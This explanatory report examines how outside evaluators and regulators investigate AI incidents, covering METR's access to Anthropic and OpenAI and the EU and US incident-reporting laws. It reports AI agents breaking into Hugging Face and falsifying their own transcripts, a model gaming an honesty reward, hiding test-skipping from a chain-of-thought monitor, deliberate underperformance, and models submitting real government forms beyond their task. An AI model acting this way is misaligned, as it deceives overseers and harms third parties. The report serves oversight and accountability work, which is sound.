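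The best evidence that the August changes worked would be a fall in serious incidents, measured the same way before and after. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further misconduct, including a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the break-ins. But the number of cases a company reports also depends on how closely it monitors its models, and Anthropic had recently extended its monitoring to most of its internal use of agents.

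### Learning from a success

Developers can also use an explanation of why a system does well. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that human players had missed and tested whether grandmasters could learn them.

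Before AlphaZero moves, it compares many possible sequences of moves. The researchers took the sequence it preferred and a worse one, and looked for a pattern in the network's activations that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred sequence. They represented the pattern as a list of numbers, *v*, and chose the *v* with the smallest total size (ignoring signs) that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*

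Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations at step *t* of the preferred and the worse sequence. Keeping the total small makes most of the numbers zero, which helps leave out irrelevant information. If a plan was meant to avoid something, the inequality was reversed.

Each *v* was only a candidate concept. To find the teachable ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not describe them consistently better than patterns from human games.

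The weaker program improved much more when it was trained on examples of a concept than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It would have needed between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training by playing against itself to reach the same level. Knowing what a strong system relies on can therefore help developers choose examples for training a weaker one.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a three-stage test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody had named or described the concepts to them.

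| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opposing king's defences, then retreated it to the same square. In one continuation, White gives up the queen, which works only because of that weakness.

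Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Apart from the small number of players, the main doubt is whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just learned to look for strange moves. The study included a comparison group that studied random positions for the weaker program, but not for the grandmasters. The scoring may also have missed some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that players in the final stage often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

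### When a repair hides the fault

A developer can also make a fault harder to see without making it less common. Suppose the coding agent's developers add a scorer that reads its chain of thought and deducts points whenever the agent writes that it will skip the tests. The agent can avoid losing points by running the tests, or by skipping them without writing that it will. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so it may teach the agent to skip the tests without saying so, which is easier than waiting two hours for them.

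Suppose the agent originally skipped the tests in 40 of 100 runs and admitted doing so in 30 of them. After the new training, it admits doing so in only 2 of 100 runs. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would show a drop from 30 to 2, but the agent might now be skipping the tests in 3 runs or still in 40. To find out, the developers need evidence that the training did not use, such as the testing service's log.

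Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos Preview. It had added a reward meant to encourage honesty, but the model learned to earn it by overusing disclaimers and caveats, which the scorer rated as honest.

Developers may train on chains of thought by accident. Anthropic says it works hard to avoid this because it fears such training teaches a model to hide its actual reasoning. But in spring 2026 it found that several misconfigurations had caused it to train on chains of thought in a fraction of its runs. It responded by requiring rewards and training tasks to follow an agreed specification, and by adding technical measures to keep chains of thought from affecting the score.

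Monitors can create the same hazard if the model learns to avoid them. When Anthropic added a monitor for escape attempts to its training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade detection. Developers can also keep some tests and monitors out of training. Anthropic now runs its simulations of the summer's incidents before each release. The results would be hard to interpret if it trained models to pass those simulations.

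The safest repair is to change whatever rewarded the bad behaviour. For the coding agent, developers can use a scorer that checks the final report against an independent log and gives no credit for tests that never ran. If the agent has already learned to cheat, they can return to a copy saved before then, as Anthropic did in February, and correct the tasks before resuming training. This takes longer than penalising the incriminating sentence, but developers can still read the agent's chain of thought to help check whether the repair worked.

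## How much access do outside evaluators need, and how much do they get?

Suppose the coding agent's developer announces that it has corrected the scorer and retrained the agent, and that false reports have fallen from 40 in 100 runs to 3. An outside evaluator who can run the agent can count false reports to check the new figure. But the evaluator needs the training records to check that the old scorer caused the problem, and the company's internal logs to check that the agent also behaves well in the company's own projects.

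Most outside evaluators have had only black-box access, which lets them send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect and alter the model's internal activity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argued that evaluators need white-box access, as well as documents, code and data from the developer. One reason it gave is that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs.

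Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains one particular sequence of five words, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 3 × 10²³ such sequences (50,000⁵), and an evaluator who tried a million a second would need about ten billion years to try them all. With white-box access, the evaluator can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output and use this to guide the search, though it may still fail.

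### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time to work, and each higher level includes what the one below it offers.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
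| 1 (black-box) | Queries, chains of thought, versions from several stages of training, and a version not trained to refuse harmful requests | The system prompt, the topics covered in training, details of safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| 2 (grey-box) | The probability of each token, control over how the model chooses tokens, and further training on the evaluator's own data | The model's settings in use, and detailed methods for internal tests | At least 20 working days |
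| 3 (white-box) | Full access to internal activity, including the ability to change it | A detailed breakdown of the training data, and full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 working days |

At level 1, an evaluator can test claims about which features of a situation prompt a behaviour, for example by re-running the coding agent with slow and fast tests. The evaluator can also compare versions from different stages of training to find when a behaviour began. If false reports became common between two stages, something in that period of training probably caused them, but the evaluator can't see what it was.

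Level 2 makes rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose the agent falsely writes "All tests pass" once in 1,000 runs. The standard error of a small rate *p* estimated from *n* runs is about √(*p*/*n*), so reducing it to a tenth of *p* takes about 100/*p* runs, or 100,000 here. An evaluator who can see token probabilities needs far fewer runs, because each run shows how likely the agent was to write those exact words. This works less well if the agent can word the same falsehood in many ways.

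Level 2 access also allows further training, which can expose an ability that a model has been hiding. If a little training on similar problems raises its score sharply, the earlier low score may have been deliberate. Training a copy of the agent on false reports would show that such examples can produce the behaviour, but not that they caused it in the original.

An evaluator needs level 3 access to test claims about what inside the model produced a behaviour, for example by weakening the activations that seem to represent a suspicion of being tested. The evaluator can also look for a cause in the description of the training data. But even level 3 does not include training a new copy of the model without the examples suspected of causing the behaviour, so the developer would have to run that experiment or pay for it.

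Charnock and colleagues say that one kind of access can't always replace another. For example, a hidden trigger would be very hard to find with black-box access, even if the evaluator had all the training data. Evaluators also need time to use the access they get, but outside testers had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought level 2 was clearly within reach for the leading companies, but they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

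The levels were designed for tests of dangerous abilities and fit accident investigations poorly. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the model behind most of the agents, so for that model they didn't even reach level 1. They still learned a great deal from transcripts and from OpenAI's staff, though none of the three levels includes interviews with employees.

### An audit with a planted objective

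*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find a motive that the researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that scores answers. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model on documents describing them. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases. The model went on to exploit others too, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models favour.

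Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model, and for its cause, without knowing how it had been trained. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the data, studying the model's internal activity and probing its behaviour. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

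This fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but it is weak evidence on its own. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result can't show which mattered more. Every team studied a model with a hidden objective, so the exercise could not measure how often auditors would wrongly report one in a normal model.

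METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) doubts that the experiment shows much about whether Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated misconduct. The reviewers weren't surprised that auditors caught behaviour so broad, common and easy to trigger, especially when they had the training data. In Anthropic's later test of its tool for describing activations, auditors without the training data found a planted motive in at most 15% of attempts. This suggests that the data may have mattered a lot, though the two tests differed in other ways.

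### What companies have given METR

METR has published the terms of many of its engagements. It is funded by donations, and its standard policy is to take no payment from a company for an assessment, though it does accept free use of the companies' models.

In October 2025, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to commit sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe. METR received the complete report, a critical review by another Anthropic team, and samples of test data. It also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had penalised the model for writing about misconduct in its chain of thought.

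Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on its model's chain of thought. When METR, an outside evaluator, asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR managed to interview only one person before publishing. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training. These checks can help an honest developer find its errors, but a dishonest one could probably have evaded them.

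Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). Some answers reassured METR and others did not. In one, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable of this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

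Around the same time, METR ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review unpublished evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. It then needed each company's approval to disclose unpublished evidence, but the companies had no editorial control over the public report.

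METR's access to Anthropic varied greatly within a few weeks in autumn 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced that it would give METR "employee-like access". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing.

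In the table, "None, by policy" means that the entry is based on METR's general policy, as METR described it in August 2026, and not on a statement about that engagement.

| METR's work | Material seen | Payment | Company's control over publication | Could METR say what the company removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Complete report, internal review, sample data, written answers, one formal interview | None, by policy | Review before publication under a confidentiality agreement | It could comment on cuts to Anthropic's report, and said Anthropic had changed nothing in the review |
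| Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026) | Internal models, chains of thought and unpublished evidence from four companies | None, by policy | Approval of unpublished evidence, but no editorial control | Yes, in a summary statement |
| Review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Complete report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | None, by policy | Redaction and a veto | Yes, and it disclosed one rewording |
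| Investigation of OpenAI's agents (August 2026) | Over 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts, interviews | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | Redaction | Yes, in wording agreed with OpenAI |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section (October 2026) | Internal report only | None, by policy | Redaction and a veto | It stated that there were no redactions |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic (November 2026) | Private report, extensive internal data, about fifteen interviews | None, but free model use | Redaction | Yes, including whether findings depended on what was removed |

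A veto is more dangerous than a right to redact, because readers may never learn that a company has used it. If a company blocked every critical review, the published ones would all be reassuring. In March 2026 METR had some protection against this, because Anthropic let it say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR said then that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. In its account of the November terms, METR doesn't mention a veto.

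METR has also published unfavorable conclusions. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report in response.

### When the best evidence stays secret

The November assessment shows that readers may be able to check little even when evaluators have seen a lot. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests. METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems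 or unreleased models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and could freely share its main conclusions about risk, including one unfavorable to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

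Readers can learn from a statement about redactions that something is missing, but they can't interpret evidence they haven't seen. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, whereas honesty would be enough if METR had only read a single number from a log. One remedy would be to have a second evaluator examine the same evidence and reach its own conclusions before seeing METR's.

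### Is an evaluator independent if the company sets the terms?

A company that decides what investigators may study and what they may publish can make itself look better without anyone lying. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also did not cover how well OpenAI had investigated the attack or what it planned to change.

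OpenAI also influenced the wording of the public report. Wijk and colleagues had quoted more than 100 chain-of-thought passages in a private report to the company, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim in the public one, so they paraphrased some of the others. After OpenAI commented on the draft, the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the evaluators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They say this pressure affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but that they stand by its substantive claims. The disclosure is valuable, though readers still can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. The pressure probably had less effect on facts, such as the number of agents involved, than on how prominently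 the report presents them.

The best argument for accepting such terms is that OpenAI did not have to let anyone in. Without this investigation, there would probably have been only OpenAI's own account. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data. The investigators think the arrangement sets an excellent precedent. Outside review can be useful even before it begins. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

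METR was free to interpret the evidence, but OpenAI decided which evidence METR could see and how much of it the public could see. It is fair to call the investigation "independent" if that means METR reached its own judgements, but misleading if it implies that METR had an investigator's powers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR has not intended to claim that it has audited anything or that it provides meaningful oversight.

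Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard better than a paid consultant would. The operational part is harder to meet, since METR can't do this kind of work unless companies keep giving it access.

Companies have been offering more access, though sometimes less than they promised. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, but Anthropic can still require them to redact sensitive findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. In November the company signed agreements with four assessors,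 including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

Access alone is also not enough. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, who says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. If METR publishes a test that others can run, a second evaluator can check the result without seeing any confidential information, but they can't repeat an interview with an engineer in the same way.

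### Why developers limit access

Developers have four main reasons for limiting access: trade secrets, security, their users' privacy and the time of their staff.

Trade secrets are at risk even when an evaluator never sees the weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who can read token probabilities may be able to infer a model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works with several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Companies can reduce these risks by requiring evaluators to work on company premises, or through an interface that runs white-box experiments while keeping the weights on the company's servers. They can also give each evaluator only the information a task requires and record every file they open.

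The security risk is real, because an organisation that holds the secrets of several AI companies is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information leaked in either case, but it called both near misses and spent more on security.

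METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. This reduces the damage if one account or one person is compromised. But few colleagues can then check the work, which is a drawback when the evidence is ambiguous. In the October 2025 review, METR at first had to restrict Anthropic's material to a small team and could share it with the rest of its core staff only later.

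Privacy is a good reason to keep customers' conversations from outsiders. Even Anthropic's own engineers had limited access to them when they were looking for the faults of August 2025. But privacy doesn't justify withholding records of a company's own tests, which the investigators needed at OpenAI. For questions about public use, a company could let evaluators run approved searches that return only totals. There are more elaborate tools for studying data without revealing it, but Charnock and colleagues say they are not yet efficient enough for large-scale work. Some also require all parties to be online at once.

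The most ordinary objection to giving evaluators more access is that it takes staff time, and this is often fair. OpenAI's employees had to answer questions and assemble data while they were still investigating the attack. A long evaluation before release can also delay a product, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the company sells something different from what the evaluator tested. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms to shorten negotiations, and a single employee to coordinate each evaluation. Companies could also start with level 1 access for minor updates and give deeper access only for models with much greater abilities.

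These measures answer many of the objections, but they don't resolve the conflict in the November assessment, where the facts that mattered most for judging the risk could also help a competitor build better AI.

### Should the evidence itself be public?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face attack but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks it is too early to focus on verifying companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI, because most of the claims are too vague to be proved or disproved. Instead, Cotra argues, evaluators should form hypotheses about the risk and look for ways to test them.

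Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. Companies could copy safety methods that work, which they rarely learn about privately because sharing details with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress than the companies' employees do, could join the debate over standards. People could also judge the evaluators, because a verdict alone doesn't show whether an evaluator investigated well or was just friendly to the company.

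This is a persuasive case for publishing more, especially because those being evaluated often choose the evaluator. But Cotra overstates how well the Hugging Face report lets readers judge the evidence for themselves, telling careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". Readers have a detailed account of the methods, but they can't search the transcripts for evidence against the report's conclusions, and Cotra acknowledges that the investigators did not publish their prompts or code.

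Publishing can also do harm, because details of a model's weaknesses may help criminals and details of a test may help future models pass it. For instance, OpenAI's agents planned their cheating around the published description of ExploitGym. Evaluators could avoid some of this harm by publishing past transcripts and results while keeping a set of current tests secret.

AI companies have not become steadily more open. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, including their training data, computing power and effects on society. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, since its researchers revised the questions and added new companies. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose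 a great deal and still sell AI models, though IBM was not competing to build the most powerful ones.

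## What can regulators find out under current law?

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the attack on Hugging Face, but it chose what they could study. A regulator can insist on answers only if the law gives it the means. To find out why an AI system failed, it may need five powers:

- to be told of an incident
- to have the developer keep records of it
- to demand documents and testimony
- to examine the model
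- to order an independent investigation

Regulators need incident reports, retained documents and access to models, but laws often grant one of these without the others. A regulator told only of the attack would have known that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but not that many of them had looked for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. A regulator with the power to demand documents can't obtain those the developer has deleted. Even with every document, a regulator would need access to the models to repeat the experiments in which Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 had assumed it had permission to attack.

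### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that score loan applicants or help diagnose patients, and another for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots.

The rules for high-risk systems come closest to what an investigator would ask for. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. Article 13 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to give deployers instructions. These must cover the system's accuracy and limits, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and how to collect and interpret the logs. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate and must normally report the incident within 15 days of learning of it. The provider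 may not alter the system in a way that could interfere with a later search for the cause until it has told the authorities.

These rules are of little use so far. Amendments in 2026 postponed most of the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The duty to report incidents is in a different part of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it will have no effect until the other requirements apply.

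The rules for general-purpose models already apply. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". This duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to assess whether a provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

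The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, makes the reporting duty more specific. Signatories, including OpenAI, promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, to include an analysis of its root cause, and to keep the records for at least five years. But the developer writes the analysis, and *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with one another.

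### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed similar laws on "frontier models", meaning models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Many of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the main requirements in SB 315 start a year later.

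All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents". *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares the deadlines. California allows 15 days and the other two allow 72 hours, but all three shorten this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

An incident report to California under SB 53 can be very short. *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, a proposal from the legal think tank LawAI, lists what the report must contain: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 does not authorise the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, to require a technical investigation or a follow-up. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of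 their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but LawAI points out that a company that assesses its risks less thoroughly will have less to send.

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticises all three states' laws for requiring developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could therefore file an accurate report on time, let its logs expire and never look for the cause, without breaching its duty to report. Once the logs were gone, nobody else could find the cause either. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack started weeks after it ended and depended on transcripts that OpenAI had kept.

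The public will learn even less than regulators. New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2027, as an analysis by the California Legislature explains.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require an independent audit. Every year from 2028, large developers must hire an auditor who has no financial interest in them beyond a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The auditor may see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to view it on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted report and sends a redacted copy to the state, so the regulator may see less than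 the auditor did.

The audit is better than trusting a company's description of itself, but it only checks whether the company has complied with the law. The auditor has to explain any material deviation from the rules, but not why a model misbehaved. A company could therefore pass in a year when its agents attacked somebody and nobody found out why.

### The US federal government

No federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the narrower rules that may apply. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Other laws cover leaks of personal data. If a company finds alarming behaviour in a test, but no data has leaked and no customer has been injured,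 it may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

The White House took a harder line in October 2026, after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, which failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, responded that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and that this was "not optional".

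It is doubtful whether the Force can compel anyone. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the Force's statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or penalise a company that ignored it.

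A week later, three federal agencies that work on technical standards and security (NIST, NSA and CISA) published much more detailed advice. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and thereby compromises the limits or human oversight its operator has imposed. The visa applications appear to fit this definition. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agent did, analyse the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting. These steps describe an investigation well, but all ten practices are voluntary.

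The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to provide evidence. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC may obtain evidence that no state could require under its AI law. But its task is to decide whether a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, and it could do that without learning what in training made a model reckless.

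Congress is considering giving regulators stronger powers, though none of the proposals had become law by 4 December 2026. Merken and Scarcella mention one that would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three broader ones: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would give the government the most access by placing its evaluators inside AI companies.

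| Power | EU, for the most capable general-purpose models | California, New York and Illinois | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be told of an incident | Yes, without undue delay | Yes, within 15 days (California) or 72 hours | A White House demand with no stated penalty |
| To have records kept | Five years, for companies that sign the Code | No rule on what incident evidence to keep | Voluntary guidance |
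| To demand documents and testimony | Yes for documents, backed by fines | Mainly through general law-enforcement powers | Yes, by the FTC in consumer protection cases |
| To examine the model | Yes | No specific power | Only by agreement |
| To order an independent investigation | No, but the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model | No, though Illinois will require a compliance audit | No |

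### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

About 700 agents had taken part in breaking into another company, but California officials said the attack fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI. Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident apply only after serious harm. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured, and the category for catastrophes starts at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

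The closest fit is the remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their own transcripts. But the category applies only if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and a company could argue in good faith that a few crude forgeries, aimed at an automated scorer, did not demonstrate that. LawAI thinks developers cannot judge this with confidence. It adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model behind most of the agents was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

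New York and Illinois would probably have learned no more, even if their laws had been in force. Illinois defines a critical safety incident in nearly the same way as California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with the legislature to amend it, and Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, reports that the amendments brought it closer to California's law.

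OpenAI notified the EU, but it is unclear whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) examines this question. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly describe the attack, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading the Act did not require OpenAI to report it.

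The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, such as a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. Bastians and Herbosch infer that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. This reading is sensible because the rule is meant to warn regulators about dangerous models, but courts don't have to follow the guidelines or the Code of Practice.

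Another difficulty is that the Act covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the internal model behind most of the agents. The other agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, during the incident. Bastians and Herbosch think that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a useful report would then have to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had carried out the same attack alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to tell anyone in Europe.

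This uncertainty appears to have affected reporting in other cases. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

The attack on Hugging Face would easily count as a control incident under the US federal guidance, because the definition depends on what the agents did, not on how much harm followed. A developer can establish within days whether an agent left its test environment, but may never be able to say how much closer the agent brought the world to a catastrophe.

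### What air accident investigators can do

In aviation, one body can hold all five powers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) receives immediate notice of an accident, can subpoena records and witnesses, takes charge of the wreckage and runs the investigation itself. Airliners carry recorders that store the crew's voices and many measurements, such as speed, altitude and control positions. The manufacturer's engineers usually take part because they know the aircraft best, but the board directs them and writes the conclusions.

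The board also keeps learning separate from blame. Under international rules, the only purpose of these investigations is to prevent accidents. US law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although victims can still sue and use other evidence. Because the board does not regulate airlines, it has no approvals of its own to defend when it asks whether the regulator made a mistake.

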